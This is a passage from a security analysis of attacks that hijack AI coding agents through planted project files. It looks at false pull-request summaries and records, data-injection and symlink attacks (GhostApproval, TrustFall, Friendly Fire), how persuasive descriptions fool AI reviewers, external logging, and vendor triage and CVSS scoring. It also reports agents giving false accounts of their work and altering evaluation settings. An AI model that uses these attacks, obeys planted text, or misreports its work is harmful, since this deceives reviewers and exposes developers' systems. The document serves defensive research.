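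An attacker who already has code execution does not need most of this, because he can write to the configuration file directly. The study's explanation of why the command survives is more useful. Once a configuration works, developers rarely reopen the file unless an error appears, and the tools often run its commands in the background. In the researchers' user study, over half of the participants left configuration tasks to an agent. This habit may help a hijacker, because a developer who asked the agent to change a configuration file will not be surprised to find it changed, whereas a script's unexplained edit to the same file may puzzle her.

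How much a hijacked agent can do without asking depends on what its configuration already permits. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 3,171 public GitHub repositories, 2,660 of which combined several kinds of agent component, such as settings, reusable skills and connections to outside tools. They looked for three kinds of exposure in this larger group and found at least one in 409 repositories, or 15.4%:

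| Exposure | Share of the 2,660 repositories |
|---|---|
| An outside tool package with no fixed version | 9.8% |
| A skill that approves broad use of tools in advance | 3.8% |
| Settings that let the agent run broad classes of command without asking | 2.5% |

The categories overlap. The most common exposure mainly gives an attacker a foothold, since a malicious new release of the tool package could reach the developer's machine without any change to the project. The other two help an attacker who controls only text, because they remove approval prompts that might have stopped the attack. They do little for malware that already runs as the developer, because it can act without the agent's approval, but they do help if that malware is inside a sandbox and the agent can act outside it.

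Kapner and colleagues counted what the files declare but did not test what happens when an agent loads them. They also found repositories through channels that favour projects advertising their agent tools, so 15.4% is not an estimate for software in general. They excluded 1,633 candidates that contained only instruction files, the kind of file NVIDIA's library planted.

### Cost

A fixed script costs nothing extra for each new victim. When malware calls a model, someone has to pay for every request, and Google's researchers think APT28 avoided paying by using stolen access tokens for PROMPTSTEAL. An attacker who hijacks a victim's agent charges the work to the victim. If studying a project and fitting a change to it took $2 of model use, an attacker with 1,700 victims, as many as in the Nx case, would save $3,400, which might matter to a petty criminal but hardly to a government.

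The market for stolen accounts suggests that attackers care about the price of good models. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during the year. Some malware now searches the configuration files of coding assistants for model access keys. Vyskočil and colleagues describe a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to model providers, as an attempt to steal such keys. For an attacker with a network connection, stealing the key is usually better than hijacking the agent, because he can then use the victim's account from his own computer, with his own prompts and at any hour, until someone notices the charges.

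Hijacking a victim's agent also has practical drawbacks. The attacker can't choose the model, and he may not know in advance whether the agent will refuse, run out of credit or search the wrong folder, all of which happened in the Nx attack. With his own agent, he can test and correct his instructions before any victim sees them. Google's September report, as Mitchell relates it, describes an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a growing shift to frameworks in which several agents work together. As attackers' own agents improve, attackers gain less from using a victim's agent on any machine with an open connection. But a better agent on the attacker's own computer does not get him into an offline sandbox or a connected service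 that only the victim's agent can open.

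## What changes when the agent's own account of its work is false?

A hijacked agent also writes the account of what it did. A false account makes other damage harder to notice and slower to repair, though it does no damage by itself. This applies to everything the attacker does through the agent, from weakening the discount check to stealing a key, so a risk estimate should list false accounts separately and include their effect on every other harm.

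### Two checks that fail together

Suppose an AI reviewer and then a colleague examine each pull request for the online shop, and each has missed one harmful change in five. If their misses were unrelated, 4% of harmful changes would get past both.

But suppose both reviewers start from the summary and look closely only at the parts of the diff that it mentions. If the summary mentions the harmful part of four in every five harmful changes, both reviewers catch those four and miss the fifth. Each reviewer still misses 20% of harmful changes, but now the same 20% get past both. An attacker who controls the summary can leave out the harmful part every time, and then every harmful change gets through.

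False records also delay the repair. Suppose a weakened discount check costs the shop $200 a day, and the developer needs 10 days to trace the loss to the right change, or 30 if the commit messages are false. The expected loss from one attempt is the chance that it gets through, multiplied by the daily cost and the number of days. With ordinary records, that is 20% × $200 × 10, or $400. With false ones, it is 100% × $200 × 30, or $6,000. A company that treated the two reviews as independent would have expected to lose $80.

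These figures are invented, and real reviewers don't rely on the summary so completely, but false records will raise the loss as long as reviewers rely on the summary at all. Some of the increase may not be marginal risk, because the attacker's program could falsify some of the same records without the agent.

### Who writes each record

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) judges a record's reliability by who writes it and who else can alter it. The agent's model writes the summary, the commit messages and any report of test results, while ordinary software generates the diff and the log of tool calls. Some records, such as the model provider's own copy of each request, are on a separate system that neither the agent nor the attacker's program can write to.

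What the attacker's program can falsify without the agent depends on where it runs:

| Record | From inside Codex's default sandbox | Running as the developer, outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request summary | No | Yes, with her GitHub login |
| Commit message | No, because .git is read-only | Yes |
| Report of test results | Yes, by faking the tests' output | Yes |
| Diff | No | Only as her own laptop displays it |
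| Log of tool calls | Only if the log is in a folder it can write to | Yes, if the log is on her laptop |
| Log on a separate system | No | No |

On an unprotected laptop, the conversion lets the attacker falsify few records that he couldn't already falsify, but it may make the false records more convincing. A script can attach a stock message to a change, while the agent can describe the new delivery option accurately and leave out the attacker's line. The conversion adds more inside a sandbox, because the program couldn't otherwise change the summary or the commit message.

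A false test report belongs to the baseline in both places. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed how one can arise without anyone redirecting the agent. In that study, a small program placed between the tests and the agent changed failing results to passing ones before the agent received them. The false results entered both the agent's own record and a log of everything the model read, and they misled an AI examiner that had that log. A separate log of the programs that had run exposed all 11 false results because it contained each test program's exit code. The affected record may even be one used to judge an AI model, since OpenAI reported that its own agents had changed evaluation settings in July 2026, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

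The diff is the hardest of these records to falsify from the developer's machine. It lists the changed lines correctly, but some of those lines may be comments that the agent wrote to influence whoever reads the diff, as in NVIDIA's test.

### Planted data that the agent takes for a genuine record

An attacker can also falsify the information an agent works from, without giving it any instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who cannot execute code but knows how the agent's data is laid out. The attacker can write only where the agent will later read, such as in an email or a comment on a public project.

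An email reaches the agent as several fields, including the sender field, which the email service fills in, and the body, which the person sending the email writes. The attacker writes a body that looks like the start of a second email from someone the user trusts. An ordinary program would not be fooled because it separates fields by exact punctuation, but a language model may accept punctuation that is only roughly right and treat the false sender as genuine. The agent then continues the user's task using false information.

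The researchers made this work on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one attack, the user asked for a fix recommended by a project's maintainer, and the agent chose a harmful command from a stranger's comment that imitated the maintainer's. In another, the user asked the agent to review a pull request and merge it if it was sound. The attacker's description of the change imitated the record of a completed check, so the agent approved code it had never opened.

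By default, all three agents ask the user before running such a command. But the model wrote the explanation shown with the request and repeated its mistake there, which made the harmful action look safe. An accurate log of tool calls would have shown that the agent never fetched the code. The researchers also got three browser agents to click the wrong button. ChatGPT Atlas resisted that attack because it labels parts of a page with random codes that an attacker can't predict.

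Choi and colleagues then measured success rates. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, false entries in a common data format succeeded in 31% to 43% of attempts, and false entries in web pages in 33% to 100%. In simulated office tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2, 49.1% of 108 data attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 attacks that used planted instructions. A filter trained to recognise planted instructions detected none of the data attacks. Other defences worked better, at different costs:

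| Defence | Data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes attached to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules restricting each tool call | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

The 0.2% figure applies to instructions in material such as emails, which the model should treat as data. A coding agent is supposed to follow AGENTS.md, so the figure is not a reason to dismiss NVIDIA's attack. The models date from 2025, and current ones may do better on both tests.

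For an attacker who starts with only text, nearly all of this is added risk. An attacker whose program runs next to the agent gains less, because he can often falsify a tool's output directly, as Dai and colleagues did with the tests.

### Whether misleading descriptions work on reviewers

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. The researchers chose 33 security flaws that 20 real projects had fixed, then submitted changes that undid the fixes in private copies of those projects. When the description only named the changed files, the tools rejected 29 of the 33 changes. Stock phrases, such as a claim that an expert had written the code, improved the attacker's result in one of 264 tests, and the improvement disappeared when the researchers repeated the review.

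Arguments tailored to each change worked much better. The researchers had a language model write a detailed case for each of the 33 changes, and 15 passed at the first attempt. The model then revised the rejected descriptions up to ten times in response to the reviews, which brought the total to 32. Submitting the plain version equally often got far fewer approved. But many of the approvals were unreliable. When the researchers repeated each successful review five times, Claude Code approved the change again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

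The first-attempt result is the better guide to the risk from a hijacked agent in a private project, because the attacker usually can't practice against that project's reviewer. On the first attempt, a tailored description raised the share of harmful changes that passed review from 12% to 45%.

The same experiment tested how much of the effect came from text that an agent would write. With the pull request's description hidden, 13 of the 32 successful changes still received an approval. Hiding the commit message and code comments as well reduced that number to four, the same as with the plain description.

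*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) presented harmful changes to eight AI reviewers with 15 kinds of misleading description. Claims the reviewer couldn't check, such as a reference to an earlier approval, were the most effective. When the description claimed earlier approval, the weaker models rejected fewer than 35% of the changes. GLM-5, one of the three strongest models, also did worst on this claim. It rejected over 80% of the changes it had missed this way when they came with other descriptions. Claims that the diff contradicted, such as a mention of tests that weren't there, often failed.

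The summary in NVIDIA's test may have been of this weaker kind, since it was supposed to repeat a request that the agent had not carried out. A summary that describes real work and omits one line gives the reviewer less to contradict. But *SEVRA-BENCH* can't show how much any of these descriptions adds to an attack, because it has no plain description for comparison. Its main test is also limited to changes that at least one of two small models had already approved.

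Neither experiment used human reviewers. Dai and colleagues tested people, but on records of an agent's run instead of proposed changes. They removed, changed or invented one entry in each of 115 records and had three people read each record. At least two of the three flagged 37% of the altered records as altered, and also 10% of the untouched ones. The AI examiner that best told the two apart flagged 49% and 5%. People may also miss harmful code when nobody has altered a record. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* describes an experiment in which most of 107 developers accepted an agent's sabotage, often after hardly looking at the code.

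Some evidence suggests that reviewers notice false descriptions. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 changes written by coding agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions that clearly didn't match the code. Projects accepted 28% of these, compared with 80% of the rest, and took more than three times as long to merge the ones they accepted.

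This evidence is weaker than it looks. More than half of the mismatched changes came from GitHub Copilot, and projects accepted only 3% of those. For Codex, projects accepted 63% of changes with a mismatch and 87% of those without. The most common mismatch was a description of work that the agent had not done, and the researchers advise reviewers to check first that the diff isn't empty. A reviewer can reject an unfinished change without detecting any deception. A harmful addition that the summary leaves out is closer to what the researchers call understated scope, which accounted for 22% of the mismatches they classified.

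### The diff is still there to be read

A reviewer who reads every changed line doesn't need an honest summary. OpenAI was therefore right to ask NVIDIA whether the change would be visible in the diff, and the answer depends on how often people read diffs carefully.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 changes that agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. They found that 61% had no recorded review. Of the changes with a recorded review, humans alone had reviewed only 10%, and AI tools alone had reviewed 59%. People may also have read some changes without leaving a comment.

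In projects with changes from both agents and people, however, 29% of the agents' changes had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the people's. Humans took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's. But a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's changes. The rest included remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). People may therefore spend less of their reviewing time evaluating the code when an agent wrote it.

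Other evidence suggests more careful review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), among projects with agent-written changes, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

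The same study found that teams skip reviews selectively. In projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes went in without a review. This makes sense if teams save their attention for changes that seem risky. But if they judge the risk from the title and summary, a false description can affect whether anyone opens the diff.

The objection that the diff is visible is strong for a team that reads every line of small changes, and weaker for a team that lets summaries direct its attention. It also applies only to harm that ends up in the project's files. For example, the diff will not show that a hijacked agent looked up customers' complaints in the support system.

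### Logs that the attacker cannot rewrite

A log of tool calls would show that the agent accessed the support system, provided the attacker couldn't edit the log. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one.

A hash chain does not help if an entry was false or missing from the start. Dai and colleagues made an agent's software leave out or invent messages during 28 runs, and its hash chain detected no problem in any of them. Logs can also be incomplete without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, omitted some of the model's tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs because of how its software handled replies it couldn't accept.

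Zhao recommends a second record, written independently of the agent. In a hypothetical example, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail server, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four. The log's signature is valid, so only the server's list reveals the missing email.

Dai and colleagues built a second record of this kind for coding agents. A separate program logged which programs ran, which files changed, and the traffic between the agent and its model. Automatically comparing this log with the agent's own record caught 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The outside log needed about as much storage as the records it checked, although the researchers' version used nearly three times as much. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting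 the agent's software.

However, their method targets dishonest software, which NVIDIA's attack did not require. Codex's software could have logged every message correctly, including the misleading summary, since a model did write it. An outside log proves that the model made a statement, but not that it was true. Someone has to compare the summary with the files and commands. Giving the log to a reader may not be enough, because AI examiners who received it in the main set of runs were hardly any better at naming the fault. An automatic check would be more promising. In NVIDIA's test, it could have flagged that AGENTS.md changed during a task that gave no reason to change it.

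The location of the log matters most when the attacker can already execute code. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system that sends records of an agent's actions to a remote log, so the evidence survives even if an attacker later takes over the machine that collected it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) also keeps its log off the agent's machine, but acknowledges that someone with enough privileges on the log's machine could rewrite the whole chain of records. The operator can detect such a rewrite only if they had already stored the chain's latest fingerprint somewhere else.

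Such a log mainly helps developers repair a harmful change sooner. In the shop example, the change might still get past both reviewers, but if the log let the developer find it in 10 days instead of 30, the expected loss would fall from $6,000 to $2,000.

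## How do security teams decide whether a report adds anything?

An engineer who triages reports rarely calculates an expected loss like the shop's $6,000. She has a description of the attack, usually a working example, and a queue of other reports, so she starts with a quicker question: does the attack give the attacker anything he didn't already have? Software companies were asking this long before coding agents existed, and OpenAI asked NVIDIA a version of it in July 2025.

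### The airtight hatchway

A report adds nothing if the attack it describes works only for someone who already has the access the attack is supposed to provide. Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows at Microsoft for more than 30 years, describes such attacks as starting on the other side of the airtight hatchway. The phrase comes from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a character locked in an airlock has an escape plan that would work only from outside it.

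Chen describes a typical case in Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2023). Someone reported that a program could use a certain software component to run any command. In the attack, the victim double-clicked a malicious program, which loaded the component and passed it a command to run. Microsoft's team asked whether the attacker gained any privileges, and the finder reported none. The team then asked, "what can the attacker do that they couldn't do without this issue?", and the finder didn't know.

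Chen concludes that the attacker gained nothing from the component, which ran commands with the permissions of the program that called it. The malicious program could already do whatever those permissions allowed.

The attack requires a capability, in this case code execution as the victim, that already includes everything the attack achieves. The attacker has therefore crossed no security boundary. This argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the capability the attacker starts with includes the one he ends with. In Chen's case the claim is plainly true, because the two are the same.

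Simon Farnsworth, a reader, described the general pattern in a comment on a 2024 Microsoft column. An attacker who already has permission to do something modifies a component so that it can do the same thing, then reports the component's new ability as a flaw. Only someone with that permission could have made the modification.

The Codex attack fits this pattern exactly if the "something" is editing the shop's discount check, because the malicious library could edit the same file. If the "something" is writing the summary that a colleague reads, the attack fits the pattern on an unprotected laptop but not in Codex's offline container.

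The word "includes" in Chen's test also doesn't distinguish what is possible from what is likely. A program running as the developer could in principle make any edit that a model could make, so the test counts the agent's better-fitting edit as no gain. But marginal risk depends on how often each kind of edit would succeed, so an attack can add risk even when the test counts it as no gain.

One reader of Chen's 2023 column pointed out that on a closed system such as the Xbox, it is a security failure for an unauthorised program to run at all. Chen replied that the flaw would then be whatever let the program in, not what it did afterwards. By the same reasoning, NVIDIA's attack should be stopped by keeping malicious libraries out of the project. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility for fixes, but it doesn't measure how much harm follows when a malicious library gets in anyway.

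### The boundaries Microsoft defends

The hatchway test needs an agreed list of security boundaries, since a vendor and a researcher could otherwise disagree about what the attacker already had. Microsoft has published such a list for Windows since 2018. It asks whether a reported flaw violates the intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether the flaw is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance where that is commercially reasonable. If either answer is no, it considers a change for the next version of Windows, though it allows exceptions.

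The list has ten boundaries. For example, one user must not access another user's data without authorisation, and a sandboxed app must not tamper with anything outside its sandbox. A component missing from the list is not a boundary by default.

Microsoft also names a few places where people often expect a boundary but none exists. One is between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system. An administrator who gets code into the kernel has gained something in the everyday sense, but Microsoft reasons that administrators can already switch off security features and uninstall updates, which would defeat any attempt to isolate the kernel from them. The company has in effect made the hatchway premise its policy for this case.

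Microsoft has also limited that policy. In October 2024, it added the secure kernel, a separately protected part of Windows, to the kernel boundary. The exemption for administrators covers only the ordinary kernel. Administrator access therefore includes everything only until engineers build a protection that can withstand an administrator, and the list then has to change.

Microsoft classes User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, as defence in depth, meaning extra protection behind the main security boundaries. By default, Microsoft does not issue updates to fix bypasses of defence-in-depth features. It argues that a bypass poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must first get onto the machine through another flaw or by tricking someone.

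If the shop developer uses Windows and a malicious library running under her account rewrites AGENTS.md, the write crosses none of the ten boundaries, because the library and the file belong to the same user. A library inside a sandbox is a harder case. Its influence gets out through the pull request, but the agent is supposed to send pull requests out. Microsoft wrote these criteria for Windows, so they don't settle the matter for Codex. Microsoft has separate criteria for flaws in AI systems, called the AI Bug Bar.

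### Scoring the Codex attack twice

The scores out of ten that accompany published vulnerabilities usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. FIRST, a non-profit association of incident response teams, maintains it and released version 4 in November 2023. An analyst chooses values for eleven basic properties of a flaw, and a formula turns them into a score.

One property is the level of privileges the attacker needs beforehand, which can be none, low or high. The score is highest if he needs none. How he obtained them doesn't matter, so a malicious library that runs as the developer starts with low privileges whether she installed it or a routine update did.

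FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) uses six more properties to describe the harm, and its baseline for them is the access the attacker already had. Analysts count only an increase in access or privileges, or some other negative outcome of the attack. If an attacker needs permission to read files and ends up able to change them too, the analyst scores only the ability to change them. The baseline determines whether a harm counts, but not how much. If an attacker starts with some of the secret data and ends with all of it, the analyst scores a total loss, with no deduction for the data the attacker already had.

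An attacker's starting position can also make a new capability more valuable. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) compares two flaws that each reveal an administrator's password. One reveals it to a stranger on the internet, who may have nowhere to use it, so the analyst counts only the loss of a secret. The other reveals it to someone with an ordinary account on the machine, who can log out and return as the administrator, so the analyst counts full control. Analysts who apply the hatchway test look for capabilities that an attacker's existing access makes redundant, and they can easily overlook that the same access can make a new capability usable.

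For the six harm properties, the analyst assesses loss of secrecy, loss of integrity and loss of service, first for the vulnerable system and then for any subsequent system, meaning another system that the flaw harms. For example, if a flaw lets a program in a virtual machine delete files on the host computer, the host is a subsequent system.

In NVIDIA's attack, the attacker's code is already on the machine with low privileges and has no special defences to overcome. The developer's part counts as passive under CVSS, since one of FIRST's examples of passive interaction is a user running an application that calls a planted malicious program. Analysts could agree on all of these points and still disagree about the harm.

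An analyst who accepts OpenAI's reasoning finds no harm beyond what the library could already do, so she enters "none" for all six impact values. Debian's *CVSS::v4*, which calculates the score, then returns 0.0 regardless of the other five values.

Another analyst treats the shop's shared project as a subsequent system and the false summary as a slight loss of integrity there. The formula gives 2.4, which is low severity. If she also decides that no person took part, because the agent rather than the developer ran the malicious code, the score doubles to 4.8, which is medium severity. That decision is doubtful, since FIRST counts processes that a user has started as user involvement.

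| Judgement about NVIDIA's attack | Score |
|---|---|
| The library could already do all the harm | 0.0 |
| The false summary slightly harms the shared project | 2.4 |
| The same, and no user took part | 4.8 |

FIRST's guidance on harm supports both analysts. Under the guide, an attacker does no harm to a subsequent system by using a valid path that already crosses the boundary, which supports a score of zero since Codex exists to send pull requests. But FIRST's definition of integrity covers the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", and a false summary damages both, which supports a higher score.

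The guide gives an example of harm without any new access. An administrator uses privileges he already has to let an outsider into a system through a back door. The system keeps no logs, so nobody can establish which administrator did it. FIRST counts this as harm to integrity. A pull request in which the agent presents the attacker's change as routine work is similar, but the diff still shows the change and the agent's log may show where it came from.

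The same difficulty has come up with XWiki, wiki software that lets some users run any code they like on the server. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a contributor to the project wondered whether an attack that reaches the server's files crosses a boundary. One could argue that it doesn't, since XWiki already gives some users such access, or that it does, since most users lack that right.

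CVSS also allows analysts to score several flaws as one chain. They combine the easiest starting conditions of any flaw with the worst harm of any other. In FIRST's example, one flaw lets a stranger run code with limited effects, and another lets a local user take over the machine, so the chain lets a stranger take over the machine. If an analyst scored the arrival of a malicious library and the hijacking of the agent as a chain, she would get a high number that mostly measured the library. FIRST asks analysts to publish the separate scores beside the combined one, which would at least show how much the agent contributed.

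None of these scores measures risk. FIRST says the base score measures severity and warns against using it alone to assess risk. The base score barely accounts for how often a model obeys planted instructions. The closest property records whether an attack depends on conditions that may make it fail at times, and its only values are "none" and "present", so a hijack that works 40% of the time would get the same score as one that works 4% of the time.

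### When the user has agreed to it

Vendors also sometimes decline a report on the grounds that the user consented. This is a version of the hatchway argument in which the user granted the access that already allows the reported result.

In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described one attack that worked against six coding agents. The attacker publishes a project in which a file called project_settings.json is really a symbolic link that redirects to the list of keys that can log in to a developer's computer. The project's README asks the reader to add a line containing the attacker's key to project_settings.json. If the developer tells her agent to follow the README, the agent adds the key to the list, and the attacker can log in without a password.

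Most of these products are meant to show the user an edit before making it, or at least let her reverse it. Wiz found that none gave her an accurate choice in time:

| Product | What the user saw | Status, July 2026 | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button, after the edit | Fixed | CVE-2026-12958 |
| Cursor | The edit, under the link's name | Fixed | CVE-2026-50549 |
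| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Fixed | Pending |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons, after the edit | In progress | None listed |
| Augment | No prompt at all | In progress | None listed |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Rejected | None listed |

In Claude Code, the model's reasoning correctly described the file as a configuration file for the command line, but the prompt contained only the question of whether to edit project_settings.json. The prompt was therefore a falsified record.

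Anthropic replied within a day that the case was outside its threat model, because the user had confirmed that she trusted the folder and had then approved the edit. Wiz objects that a person who approves an edit to one file has not approved an edit to another. This objection is persuasive, because although trusting a folder may reasonably cover the files in it, the list of login keys was outside it, and she could not tell from the prompt that the edit would reach that list.

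It is less clear when Anthropic added the warning. Wiz reports that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 on follow the link and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. Anthropic told Wiz that it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report, but Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as the one in which the attack worked. Whichever account is right, Anthropic evidently thought the warning was useful, even though it didn't consider the lack of one a vulnerability. Microsoft's criteria also allow for a report that gets no security update but leads to a better product later.

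Wiz argues that most of the six vendors treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, but by its own table only three did. The severity ratings on its page also don't closely match how the products behaved. Cursor's flaw is rated critical and Amazon's high, even though Cursor waited for the user to accept the edit and Amazon's agent didn't.

Anthropic had a stronger argument in another case. It declined *TrustFall*, Adversa AI's report about running code through Claude Code, because the user had trusted the folder. *TrustFall* (Utevsky, May 2026) describes how a project can include settings that start an MCP server, a helper program that gives an agent extra tools, and further settings that approve the server in advance. Once the developer trusts the folder, the server starts with all her permissions, before the model has done anything. Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI also start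 such programs as soon as the user accepts their trust prompts.

Anthropic treats that prompt as the security boundary for everything in the project's configuration. The company had fixed a flaw in October 2025 that let these helpers start before the prompt appeared, and another in March 2026 that let a project skip the prompt. If code runs after the user says yes, Anthropic considers the boundary to be working as intended.

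Anthropic has good reasons to draw the line at the trust prompt. A developer who trusts a project normally goes on to build it and run its tests, and either step can run any code the project's author chooses. For her, trusting the project already includes code execution, so the helper program adds little beyond running sooner. The line is also easy to apply, since an engineer can check whether code ran before or after the prompt. Utevsky doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to draw it there.

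His objection is that users don't know what they are agreeing to. Before version 2.1, Claude Code warned that a project's settings could run code and offered to open the folder with the helpers disabled. The newer prompt asks whether the user created or trusts the project and says Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", but the helper can read files anywhere in the user's account. Gemini CLI lists each helper by name before it starts. Someone who only wants to read a stranger's code may well click yes in Claude Code and no in Gemini CLI.

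The consent argument fails altogether when companies run Claude Code automatically to review pull requests, because the trust prompt never appears and nobody is there to consent. Utevsky showed that a malicious pull request could start its own helper program during such a run and copy the secrets available to it, including a dummy key he had planted. Even if setting up the automation counts as consent, the company gave it before knowing what strangers would submit.

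According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files*, Codex's opening prompt warns about prompt injection, but accepting the prompt also loads the project's configuration, which can run code immediately. PromptArmor reported this and was told that the user was "already accepting the risk".

### Attackers who begin with text

Vendors have been more willing to act when the attacker starts with only text. OpenAI closed NVIDIA's report on 19 August 2025. The next day, according to Check Point Research's *OpenAI Codex CLI Command Injection Vulnerability*, OpenAI fixed a flaw in the version of Codex that runs on a developer's computer, only 13 days after Check Point reported it. Files in a project prepared by the attacker could redirect Codex to the attacker's configuration and make it run the attacker's commands. Both attacks used project files that Codex trusted, but Check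 Point's attacker had no code running on the machine until Codex ran it.

A finding from August 2026 is an even closer comparison because it involved the same instruction file as NVIDIA's. Underhill reports that Novee, a security company, presented research at the Black Hat conference on attacking the automated workflows in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used their own coding agents on GitHub. The attacks started from a GitHub issue, a public message of the kind used to report bugs. OpenAI's workflow had several stages and AGENTS.md was writable, so an attacker could put instructions in the file during one stage to steer the agent in later ones.

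OpenAI separated the stages in its own project and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. An earlier NVIDIA report about the same file had led to no change. The hatchway test explains the difference well. NVIDIA's attacker needed code execution before he could write to AGENTS.md, whereas Novee's needed only to post a message. The agent then trusted that message as an instruction, which gave the attacker an ability he didn't have at the start.

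OpenAI fixed its own workflow but did not change Codex, and the researchers warned that other companies with similar workflows might remain exposed. Google rated the flaw in its agent 10.0, the highest possible CVSS score, and changed the rules for what the agent trusts when it runs unattended. Anthropic issued several patches and a CVE number.

A report can start from text and still not fit a vendor's rules. *Friendly Fire*, which the AI Now Institute published in July 2026, describes a way to run code through both Claude Code and Codex. The researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, an ordinary Python library. The README recommended running security.sh before submitting changes. That script started a malicious program. Harmless source code with a matching name sat next to the program, which made the program look as if it had been built from that code. The researchers then asked each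 agent to test the library's security.

The agents inspected the script, judged it safe and ran it. They were running in modes where an AI classifier, rather than the user, approves most commands. The attack worked with four models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the researchers had developed it for only one of them. In some runs Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but ran it anyway. The researchers repeated the attack "numerous times" but give no success rate.

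This attack converts text into code execution, which security teams usually accept as a vulnerability. But the AI Now Institute reports that both companies' disclosure policies exclude it, without identifying the relevant clauses. One plausible reason is that the user chose a mode in which a fallible classifier makes the decisions, so a wrong decision is a known limitation rather than a breach of a security boundary.

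The institute concludes that no one should let an agent read untrusted material if it can also run arbitrary code. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, agrees about the weakness but blames the set-up. In his view, the mistake is to give one process untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to a sensitive environment, with only a classifier as protection. Either way, a rule about scope determines who pays for a report and who must answer it, but doesn't change the fact that the stranger's program ran.

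### OpenAI's second bounty programme

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate reward programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, meant to catch reports that fall between categories. Staff from this programme and the security programme sort the submissions and can transfer reports between the two.

The rule closest to NVIDIA's attack covers "attacker text" that makes a victim's agent do harm at least half the time. A second rule covers other potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents and requires "plausible and material harm". OpenAI may also reward reports outside the listed categories, case by case, if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

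It is unclear whether this rule covers an attacker who starts with code execution. The instructions that NVIDIA's library wrote into AGENTS.md came from an attacker, and they hijacked a victim's agent. But OpenAI calls this category third-party prompt injection, which suggests an outsider whose words reach the agent through a web page or an email. The rule doesn't address text that a malicious program has already placed on the machine.

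It also does not mention a baseline. If a library could have inserted the five-minute pause by itself, a triager could accept the report because the agent did something harmful, or reject it because the agent added nothing. OpenAI would have to choose, and its 2025 answer to NVIDIA suggests it would reject the report. But that answer predates the programme, which exists to accept reports that the security programme would not.

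Security teams also have to decide whether misleading a reviewer with a false summary is a harmful action in itself or only a way of hiding one. If only the hidden change counts, a report about falsified records would have to show some other damage too.

The 50% requirement is practical because models don't behave identically every time, and a triager can't confirm an attack she can't reproduce. But it is a poor guide to risk. If a malicious library reached 1,000 machines and hijacked 40% of the agents there, the attacker would control 400 agents, yet the report wouldn't meet the requirement.

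OpenAI's announcement also omits the number of attempts, which matters for attacks near the 50% threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten tries, but under a 3% chance of succeeding at least 50 times in 100. NVIDIA gave no success rate, so readers can't tell whether its attack would have qualified.

### Why vendors keep strict rules

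Even a weak report can take days to reject. Raymond Chen's 2010 Microsoft column on the airtight hatchway describes a finder who showed that a Windows function could misbehave if a program passed it malformed data. The only program known to do this was the finder's own, which could have done the damage directly because it was already running his code. Chen thought the answer was obvious, but the security team still took five days to close the report because its process required checking every supported version of Windows.

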